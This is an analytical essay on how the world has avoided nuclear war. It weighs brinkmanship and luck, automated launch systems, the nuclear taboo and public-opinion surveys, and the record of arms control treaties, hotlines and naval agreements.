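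Pauly and McDermott are right that the decision remains with people, and this answers Powell without assuming that wars start by themselves. Their evidence for how leaders would decide is weaker. Many of their examples of anger come from outside nuclear crises, including Alexander the Great's siege of Tyre and the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. These show that rage can overcome calculation, but no leader has yet started a nuclear war in a rage. The psychological experiments they cite also support opposite predictions, since anger makes people take more risks and fear makes them take fewer. If temperament matters this much, survival depends partly on who happens to be in office during a crisis.

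Deterrence may also depend on how long a leader has to calm down. McDermott (2026) expects artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles to increase time pressure on leaders and make misperception more likely.

### Did the theory mistake luck for control?

The model above assumes that leaders can know and adjust *p*. Katzenstein objects that many of Schelling's readers made this mistake, taking "chance" to mean only calculable risk when it also covered uncertainty. Schelling wrote that the uncertain element had to come from "somewhere outside of the threatener's control" and might include processes that nobody entirely understood.

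Katzenstein blames Schelling as well as his readers. He finds that Schelling was ambiguous about chance and mostly treated uncertainty as a kind of risk. Katzenstein counts 102 uses of the word "risk" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, 10 of "uncertainty" and one of "luck". Shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, the film director Stanley Kubrick asked Schelling for a plausible way a nuclear war might start, and Schelling said he could not think of one. That answer is awkward for his theory, in which leaders win disputes by making such a war more likely.

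The difference between risk and uncertainty matters in practice because a president who means to accept a 2 per cent risk in a crisis may not know about a faulty radar, or about a local commander who has permission to fire. If the true risk is 10 per cent per crisis, the cumulative risk over twenty crises is about 88 per cent. The president would have applied the rule correctly and still taken a gamble he would have refused had he known the odds.

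Pelopidas objects to redescribing luck as skilful risk management, and his objection also applies to brinkmanship. In the theory of brinkmanship, the danger makes the loser back down only because the winner cannot fully control it. Leaders do not know the odds of disaster, so they cannot claim the credit due to a gambler who chooses a game with good odds but does not control the dice. Pelopidas therefore has the stronger argument about any particular success, although a leader who ends a crisis sooner than he has to still deserves credit for skill.

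### Do leaders step back in time?

Schelling's defenders can reply that the danger makes leaders limit it. He held that both sides grow more careful as they approach the brink, because they can see what would follow. He also noticed that opponents may start to cooperate once they fear the situation more than each other, and Katzenstein thinks that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did so in October 1962. If leaders usually stop when the risk is only 0.2 per cent, twenty crises carry a cumulative risk of about 4 per cent, and survival would owe much more to fear and good judgement than to luck.

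This is a good reason not to assume a high risk in every crisis. The Soviet Union and the United States found ways out of their confrontations, and leaders who had been through the worst of them advised their successors to avoid such crises altogether. But caution only helps with dangers leaders can see. Pauly and McDermott point out that people at the top of organisations tend to overestimate their control over events. Leaders also tend to think an opponent is more united than it is, so they may mistake a junior officer's error for an order from the enemy's capital.

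The caution described in this reply also weakens the threat. If everyone expects leaders to back away at the first sign of danger, an opponent can push harder before taking a threat seriously. A leader who wants his threats believed then has to let the danger grow or give up some of his control.

### Giving the decision to a machine

One way to give up control is to let a computer fire the weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that a state might do this to make a threat more believable. A computer does not take into account whether a launch would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to. A leader who hands it the decision is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

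The Soviet Union came close to such a machine with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision. The system's purpose was to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use a fully automatic version to protect a conquest.

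Survey experiments in Britain tested the idea on 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024 and 117 members of parliament later that year. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, Vladimir Putin threatened a nuclear response that he would order himself. In another, an artificial intelligence system would launch a nuclear response automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

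In the first public survey, respondents who read about the automatic system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. Of those who read about the automatic system, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 11 per cent of the others. In the second survey, which used milder wording, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

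The members of parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39 per cent with or without automation, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved. If so, uncertainty influenced them more than the estimated risk did, which fits Katzenstein's reading of Schelling. They may also have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could blame a machine.

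The experiments are modest evidence, because people answering a survey do not face a real war. The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this to its enemies, and it would gain no leverage if they did not believe it.

Automation would not remove chance from deterrence either. It would reduce doubt about whether a leader would fire, but it would make peace depend on sensors and software. A false alarm like the one Petrov disbelieved in 1983 could then cause a launch, with no officer to question it. In the first survey, the public rated the chance of a mistaken Russian launch about 13 percentage points higher under the automatic system, while the ratings by members of parliament did not differ significantly.

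Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and they suggest international agreements to limit them. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have already made policy commitments to limit automation in nuclear command. But according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to implement or enforce the principle of human control.

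## Did a taboo stop leaders from using the bomb?

Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in its wars against North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq. None of the three had nuclear weapons at the time, and the United States held back even though it settled for a draw in Korea and lost in Vietnam. Deterrence did play some part, because the Soviet Union and later China had the bomb and supported North Korea and North Vietnam. But the Soviet Union had tested its first device less than a year before the Korean War began, and no nuclear power was going to retaliate on Iraq's behalf in 1991.

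The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called deterrence "either wrong or incomplete" as an explanation of non-use. She granted that luck played some part, but argued that American leaders also held back because they had come to see the weapons as illegitimate. She later expanded the article into a book covering the bombing of Japan and the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf.

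### How a taboo would work on a leader

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She means the belief that first use is prohibited, not the record of non-use.

The taboo covers any use of nuclear weapons, whether a small bomb dropped on soldiers in a desert or a large one dropped on a city, and people expect terrible, unpredictable consequences if anyone breaks it. It is odd for a taboo, though, because the nuclear-armed states have never accepted a legal ban on use, and they openly build the weapons and prepare to fire them.

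A taboo can restrain a president who does not share it. He may have no moral objection to a nuclear strike but decide against it because he expects protests at home and anger among allies. A president who has absorbed the taboo hardly considers the option, because he thinks of his country as one that does not do such things. Tannenwald argues that American officials moved from the first attitude towards the second, mostly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

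She tests this by tracing decisions through records of what leaders and advisers said in private. If they feared retaliation, they should have talked about Soviet bombers, and if they thought the bomb was useless, about a lack of targets. If a taboo restrained them, some should have called nuclear use unthinkable, and those who wanted to use the bomb should have complained that public feeling prevented it. Such complaints are especially good evidence, because someone who wants to use a weapon has little reason to invent a moral obstacle to it.

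### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

President Truman, the only leader who has ordered a nuclear attack, also helped found the taboo. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Tannenwald writes that during the Korean War he recoiled from using the bomb again.

Truman did not rule out using the bomb in Korea, however. In November 1950 he told reporters that its use was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. In April 1951, Truman approved the transfer of nine atomic bombs to the Air Force for possible use. American commanders also had practical reasons for restraint. They had few good targets in Korea and wanted to save a limited stockpile for a war with the Soviet Union.

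The best evidence from the Korean War comes from Truman's successor, President Eisenhower. In March 1953, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Both men saw it as an obstacle, which supports Tannenwald, but neither believed in it. In May their advisers endorsed plans for atomic attacks on China if the war widened, but an armistice in July left the plans unused. These officials saw the taboo as a drawback to using the bomb, but they might have used it anyway.

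The restraint was stronger by the time of Vietnam. Early in 1968 the American commander, General William Westmoreland, set up a small secret group to study using nuclear weapons near the besieged base at Khe Sanh. Washington told him to stop, fearing that the press would find out. Hardly anyone lived around Khe Sanh, so the usual objection to killing civilians would have had little force. Officials feared the reaction to the weapon itself, as Tannenwald's bright line would predict.

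President Nixon was less inhibited. In April 1972 he told Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than a lesser option, and Kissinger replied that this would be too much. Leaders also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Scientists advising the Pentagon had concluded in 1967 that small ones would do little against scattered guerrillas, and that American bases would be much better targets if the other side ever obtained such weapons.

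Before the Gulf War began, President George H. W. Bush decided not to answer an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear weapons, according to the memoirs of his secretary of state, James Baker. American officials deliberately left Iraq in doubt about this. A refusal made in advance looks more like a taboo than anything in the records from Korea. But Bush gave up very little by refusing, because his conventional forces were about to win easily. Colin Powell, then the top American general, recalled that a staff study had found it would take many small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi division.

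The evidence for a taboo gets stronger over time, but restraint also becomes easier. Truman and Eisenhower had the most to gain from using the bomb, and they considered it seriously. Bush, who did not need the bomb, seems hardly to have considered using it.

### Prudence and precedent

Other scholars, including T. V. Paul, describe a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. A leader can follow this tradition without thinking that nuclear use is wrong. He refrains because the first nuclear attack in decades would damage his country's reputation and set a precedent that other states might follow, perhaps against his own cities. The precedent of non-use grows more valuable the longer it lasts, so restraint can strengthen without any change in morals.

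Repetition is one of Tannenwald's four routes to the taboo. States go without using the bomb for any number of reasons, including a shortage of bombs. The habit becomes a convention, and people eventually feel obliged to keep it. A tradition of non-use may therefore be an early form of a taboo.

The difference between a taboo and a tradition of non-use matters most when a leader badly wants to use the bomb. If one low-yield weapon could destroy an enemy bunker in an empty region and end a destructive war, a leader who respects the taboo would still refuse to use it, as he would refuse to bomb a city. A leader who respects only the tradition would weigh ending the war against the precedent he would set, and he might use the weapon.

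### What Americans say they would accept

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports a survey experiment in which ordinary Americans chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about one in five preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. The experiment found that aversion to nuclear weapons was weak and depended mostly on how useful they were militarily, and it found few signs that people thought using them was unthinkable.

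In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a harder test, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents read a news story modelled on Truman's position in 1945. Iran had attacked an American warship, Congress had declared war, and the president could either invade, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Different groups read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional strike that would kill 100,000.

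Each of the strikes killing 100,000 was more popular than the invasion, while the strike killing 2 million was less popular. But approving of a president's decision is easier than making it oneself, and about 60 per cent said they would approve even of the strike that killed 2 million. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), a still larger share approved of the conventional attack. Comparing the conventional attack with the nuclear strike that also killed 100,000 separates dislike of the bomb from dislike of killing civilians. The comparison suggests that Americans have some aversion to nuclear weapons as such, though not much.

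In another version, respondents could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's then supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as a spiritual figure without political power. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that 41.1 per cent took the deal and 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike. Saving soldiers cannot have been the second group's only motive, since the deal would have saved them too. Stanford News adds that a large majority of those who favoured nuclear use thought the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government.

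The newest American study varied the number of soldiers at risk. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 adults online in September and October 2024, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Each respondent chose between continuing a ground war that the United States would win anyway and a nuclear strike that would end it at once. The supplementary tables to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* give these shares preferring the strike:

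| American deaths expected if the ground war continues | Strike killing 100,000 civilians | Strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

More than a fifth of respondents would have killed 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers, or 20,000 civilians for each soldier. When few soldiers were at risk, respondents answered almost the same way whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to large numbers.

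Later in the survey, respondents saw both bombs side by side. Among people who had first seen only the larger one, support for either nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent. Many of those who switched had rejected the bomb that killed 2 million but accepted the smaller one because it seemed better by comparison. One called it "kind of like a bargain". A strict taboo should rule out the smaller bomb even when the alternative is worse.

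The study also contains evidence of restraint. Respondents chose the ground war about 70 per cent of the time. Some called nuclear weapons evil or said that killing civilians was wrong no matter how many soldiers it would save. Others worried that an American strike would give other countries licence to use their own nuclear weapons, which is the reasoning behind the tradition of non-use. The survey didn't offer a conventional strike as an option, so its results can't separate objections to the bomb itself from objections to the deaths.

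In the scenario with 20,000 American deaths, support for using the bomb was lower in 2024 than in 2015. This is poor evidence that the taboo has recovered, because the 2024 respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, while the 2015 sample was representative.

Research outside the United States bears on a different part of Tannenwald's theory, the fear of foreign condemnation. Schwartz (2024) notes that NSC-68, an American strategy document of 1950, predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war while many more people in Western Europe would doubt that it was just. An article in Lawfare describes survey experiments in the United States and India that varied which country used the bomb. Support was no lower when an ally or partner attacked than when the respondents' own government did, and between 37 and 54 per cent backed nuclear use even by a foreign country. The experiments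 covered only two countries, and none of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons. Still, a president who expects outrage from the public in friendly countries may be overestimating it.

### Would a president be more reluctant than a survey respondent?

Tannenwald's theory could still be right despite these findings, because it mainly concerns what officials feel able to do. A survey respondent gives an opinion in a few minutes and nobody dies, whereas a president would have to give the order, after hearing objections from generals and allies. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) similarly criticize the experiments for using invented scenarios without real political stakes.

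The wording of the surveys also limits what they can show. In the Iran story, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs has already presented the nuclear strike to the president as an option. If a taboo works by keeping that option from reaching the president, the story begins after the taboo has failed. Washington's order to Westmoreland in 1968 stopped a proposal at a much earlier stage, and no survey of the public could detect that kind of restraint.

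This reply is only partly convincing, because Tannenwald herself lists public opinion among the evidence for the taboo, and fear of public anger is supposed to be one of the ways the taboo restrains leaders who do not share it. Sagan and Valentino also argue that their test was conservative, because a survey cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of a real war. In 1945, about 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan.

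The surveys are therefore strong evidence against the claim that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. They are much weaker evidence about officials, who may have been trained to treat the bomb as a last resort. If so, the restraint is limited to a fairly small group of people, and an election can replace many of them.

### Ukraine and Iran

Russia's war in Ukraine is another case in which a nuclear-armed state has struggled against an opponent without the bomb. Vladimir Putin's best-known statements were less specific than the threat to use a small nuclear weapon there that commentators often attribute to him, as in a column that the Rim Country Gazette, an American blog, republished in October 2026. On the day of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. That September he said Russia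 would use all available means if its territorial integrity were threatened, and that he was not bluffing. In March 2023, as Katzenstein recounts, he announced plans to station tactical nuclear warheads in Belarus.

The first two warnings were meant above all to keep NATO out of the war. They count against Tannenwald's 2005 claim that direct nuclear threats to deter a conventional attack had become practically unthinkable. Putin made such threats repeatedly without Russia becoming a complete outcast. If there was a taboo on threatening to use the bomb, it has weakened considerably.

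Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, though, even while retreating. Putin said in October 2022 that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would have no political or military point. The column attributes Russia's restraint to fear of the American response, and one expert it cites thinks Putin would not risk angering China, which firmly opposes the use of tactical nuclear weapons. These are all prudential reasons. China's opposition might reflect a moral norm, but it would restrain Putin even if he didn't care about the norm himself.

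The 2026 war between the United States and Iran came close to the survey scenario. According to the same column, President Trump warned at various times that he would bring Iran's leaders "back to the Stone Ages" and that an entire civilisation would disappear. Neither phrase mentions a nuclear weapon. He later told the broadcaster Newsmax that he had meant a very large non-nuclear bomb and did not intend to use nuclear weapons in Iran.

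That denial is slight evidence for the taboo, since a president who regarded the bomb as just another weapon would have less reason to disown the threat. But he might also have disowned it because he never meant it. The episode also doesn't show him refusing a nuclear strike that he needed, which a test of his restraint would require.

### Who made the taboo?

In the 1950s, senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. The Eisenhower administration resisted the growing taboo and tried to promote selective use, so the government that the taboo restrained did not design it.

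Some people deliberately worked to create a taboo. The United Nations General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons in its first resolution, in January 1946. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition to ban the bomb, and it collected 500 million signatures. Many who signed were sincere, but the petition also suited the Soviet Union, which was building its own bombs and wanted to discredit a weapon in which the United States was far ahead.

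Other contributions to the taboo were nearly accidental. Vannevar Bush, an American science administrator, drafted the November 1945 diplomatic statement that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" goes back to, and he later said he had mainly meant biological weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined the category to include atomic weapons alongside poison gas and germs. This gave diplomats a standard way to treat the bomb as different in kind from conventional weapons, and later treaties built on it. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* quotes Tannenwald as saying that this sense of difference is now the most important restraint on nuclear weapons.

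The taboo is best classed as unplanned restraint, although campaigners designed parts of it. Its survival through the first ten years also owed something to luck. After the Second World War, leaders could have treated the bomb as part of the ordinary bombing of cities, or like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War and mostly left alone in the Second. Truman favoured treating it like gas when he put the bombs under a civilian commission in 1946 and reserved the decision to use them for the president. Another president might have given them to the Air Force, which saw the bomb as an addition to its existing plans.

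The Korean War could have undone his work. Stalin died in March 1953, his successors wanted the war over, and the armistice came two months after Eisenhower's advisers had endorsed the plans for atomic attacks. If Stalin had lived and the talks had collapsed, the United States might have used atomic bombs in a second war within eight years of the first. If the attacks had worked, armies everywhere might have treated small nuclear weapons as heavy artillery. Or the attacks might have caused such horror that the taboo formed sooner. There is no good way to tell which was more likely.

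## Did treaties and hotlines keep war away?

Governments negotiated and signed dozens of nuclear agreements, which are the clearest candidates for design, unlike the nuclear taboo, which nobody planned as a whole. Some agreements aimed to keep the bomb from spreading to more countries. Others aimed to stop one side from misreading the other, or to make a first strike less tempting. An agreement can achieve one of these aims and have no effect on the others, so each claimed effect needs its own evidence.

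### Kennedy's forecast

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. More than sixty years later, there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

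More nuclear states would have meant more chances for something to go wrong. With 25, there would be 300 pairs that could come into conflict, instead of today's 36, and every new arsenal brings its own accidents and false alarms. New arsenals also tend to be small and exposed, which may tempt a rival to destroy them early.

The main agreement against this danger is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments began signing in 1968. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes a bargain in which the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament and help others acquire peaceful nuclear technology, and everyone else would never seek the bomb. Many countries without the bomb thought this unfair, and Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed".

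The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is supposed to work mainly by reducing suspicion. A country that would rather not build a bomb may build one anyway if it thinks its neighbour is doing so. Members therefore declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the accounts and monitor the sites with seals and cameras. Only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

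That record is a little less impressive than it looks. North Korea separated some plutonium while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Another member, Iraq, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Do states join because they don't want the bomb?

A country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. South Africa, for example, decided to disarm and took its bombs apart before it joined in 1991.

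Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how inclined each country was to make such commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had helped keep the number of nuclear states low, although some members had broken their promises.

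Other researchers have been less sure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces Fuhrmann and Lupu's table of 13 quantitative studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The article discusses whether statistics can answer the question, and there are good reasons for doubt. A government may readily sign treaties on trade or the environment and still want a bomb because of a dangerous neighbour. Nearly every country now belongs to the NPT, and the few that never joined include India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted the bomb and built it.

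American pressure is another explanation. The historian Gavin writes in *Beyond Deterrence* that scores of countries had the money and technology for nuclear weapons. He thinks fewer than ten have them partly because the United States worked so hard to stop the rest, friends and enemies alike, through alliances, norms and threats. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to give up secret nuclear programmes.

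The pressure and the treaty probably strengthened each other. A threat to withdraw protection can stop a weapons programme only if someone detects the programme, and inspections make detection more likely. The Soviet Union also cooperated with the United States, its main rival, against the spread of the bomb. Governments limited the number of nuclear states on purpose, so the limit counts as design, however much the treaty itself contributed.

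It is harder to say how much the efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen if those efforts failed, and a country able to build a bomb will not necessarily want one, so policy alone cannot account for the whole gap between his 25 nuclear powers and today's nine. The policy also had a drawback, because the United States persuaded allies to do without their own bombs by promising to risk nuclear war for them. And stopping the spread does not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, which already had the bomb, did not use it on each other.

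### The hotline

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The first version used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Written text gave each side an exact record and time to translate it.

The best evidence that the hotline helped comes from the Six-Day War of 1967, when the United States supported Israel and the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken the aircraft for an American entry into the war, the kind of misunderstanding the hotline was built to prevent.

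Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. So the hotline could carry a threat as quickly as a reassurance. It was also not the only reason the two powers stayed out of the war, because neither leader wanted to join it and both could explain themselves through their embassies.

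A hotline helps only when leaders have time to write to each other and some reason to believe the reply. It is little use during a false missile warning, when leaders have only minutes to decide. A denial from the other side would also prove little, since an enemy that had launched an attack would deny it too.

### Rules for ships and missiles

American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. If other Soviet forces had believed that the carrier shot the bomber down, they might have fired back.

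Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, and to signal their intentions when they manoeuvred close together. Officers from both sides also met every year to go through complaints. The two governments had agreed to give up much of the naval equivalent of Schelling's purest example of brinkmanship, a pilot buzzing another aircraft.

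Naval officers reported fewer serious incidents after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* in the title of a 1985 article. This is stronger evidence than exists for most treaties, because close encounters at sea were frequent enough for people to notice a change. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to protest their passage through waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

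Launch notifications prevent a different mistake, that of taking another country's missile test for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The notices go through nuclear risk reduction centres staffed around the clock in the two capitals. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recounts how, on 11 September 2001, the centres helped reassure the Kremlin that the American forces' defensive alert was not aimed at Russia.

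In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar operators, who raised an alarm. The failure shows why such notices matter, and also that a signed agreement cannot guarantee they will reach the people watching the radar.

### Fewer reasons to strike first

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) dealt with the weapons themselves, mainly to keep either side from gaining by firing first.

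Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything can destroy only 500 silos, leaving the victim 500 missiles to fire back. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Both sides would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Submarines reduce this danger but do not remove the fear of losing the silos.

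The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the number of warheads. The United States was already fitting several warheads to each missile, and the Soviet Union soon followed, so the number of warheads grew while the agreement was in force. START II, signed in 1993, was the agreement best suited to reducing the temptation to strike first, because it would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. But it never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026).

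The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences for a similar reason. A defence that could not stop 1,000 missiles might stop the 50 that the other side had left after a surprise attack, which would make the surprise attack more attractive. Neither side built a nationwide defence during the treaty's thirty years. The weakness of the technology may explain this as well as the treaty does. The United States closed its one permitted site in 1976, within months of finishing it, because it offered so little protection.

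The strongest case for treaties is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, while inspectors from the other side watched. The destroyed missiles included American ones in West Germany that could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union in around ten minutes. Soviet leaders then had less reason to fear a sudden attack, although submarines near the coast could still strike quickly.

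Later treaties, including START I in 1991 and New START in 2010, reduced the number of nuclear weapons. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* names predictability as a main benefit of such agreements. Military planners who can check what the other side has do not need to prepare for the worst case.

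In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit the treaties with the steep fall in both arsenals since the Cold War. This is partly right, but governments also made large cuts without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Better relations would probably have led to big reductions anyway, but the treaties made the reductions easier to verify and harder to reverse.

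### The frights came first

Most of these agreements followed a scare. The hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests came the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the rules for ships came after the collisions, and the risk reduction centres and the INF Treaty came four years after the alarms of 1983. The agreements can't explain how the world survived the crises that prompted them, because something else had already prevented war and given governments the chance to learn.

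In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray objected more broadly that rivals cannot reach serious arms control agreements when war is a real possibility, and hardly need them when relations are good enough to reach them. Gavin's history partly supports him. Tension between the superpowers began to ease before the agreements of 1972, which did not prevent renewed hostility by the early 1980s.

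Twenty years of nuclear diplomacy did not prevent the 1983 satellite alarm that Petrov disbelieved, or Soviet fears the same year that a NATO exercise might hide a real attack. That November, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. By then the SALT limits on offensive missiles had no legal force, because the 1972 agreement had expired in 1977 and its successor, signed in 1979, had never taken effect.

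Gray's objection is persuasive for treaties that limit arsenals, but less so for practical arrangements such as the hotline and the naval rules. Those stayed in use through 1983 because even governments that distrust each other gain by avoiding a collision. The false alarm that year revealed a gap in the agreements more than a failure of them, since none could prevent a satellite from registering sunlight as missiles.

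### Peace after the treaties

If treaties kept war away, losing them should make war more likely. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. Russia has since used against Ukraine a new missile with a range the INF Treaty had banned, though without a nuclear warhead.

New START had weakened long before it expired. The Covid-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year.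 President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally answered.

Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. American officials suggested they might want to exceed them. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began to expand its arsenal, Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles faster than the United States could. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so without inspections neither side can easily check whether the other is keeping to the limits.

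*After New START* (2026) describes the treaty's expiry as leaving the United States and Russia without legally binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s. This overlooks the period between 1977 and 1994, when no binding limits on long-range missiles were in force until START I took effect. For much of that period, both governments roughly kept to the SALT limits anyway. Informal restraint can evidently last for years, though the nuclear scares of 1983 also happened during that period.

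No new limits have replaced New START. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement gave no steps towards limiting arsenals, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* adds that it set no timetable. The three leaders did repeat President Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The INF Treaty followed two years after the original statement. But the five recognised nuclear powers also repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

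The absence of nuclear war since these treaties ended is very weak evidence about whether they mattered. Suppose that the INF Treaty had kept the risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent a year and that losing it doubled the risk. The chance of seven years without a nuclear war would fall only from about 93 to about 87 per cent. New START expired less than a year ago, and Russia claimed to be observing its limits afterwards. Building and deploying more weapons also takes time, so any added danger may come later.

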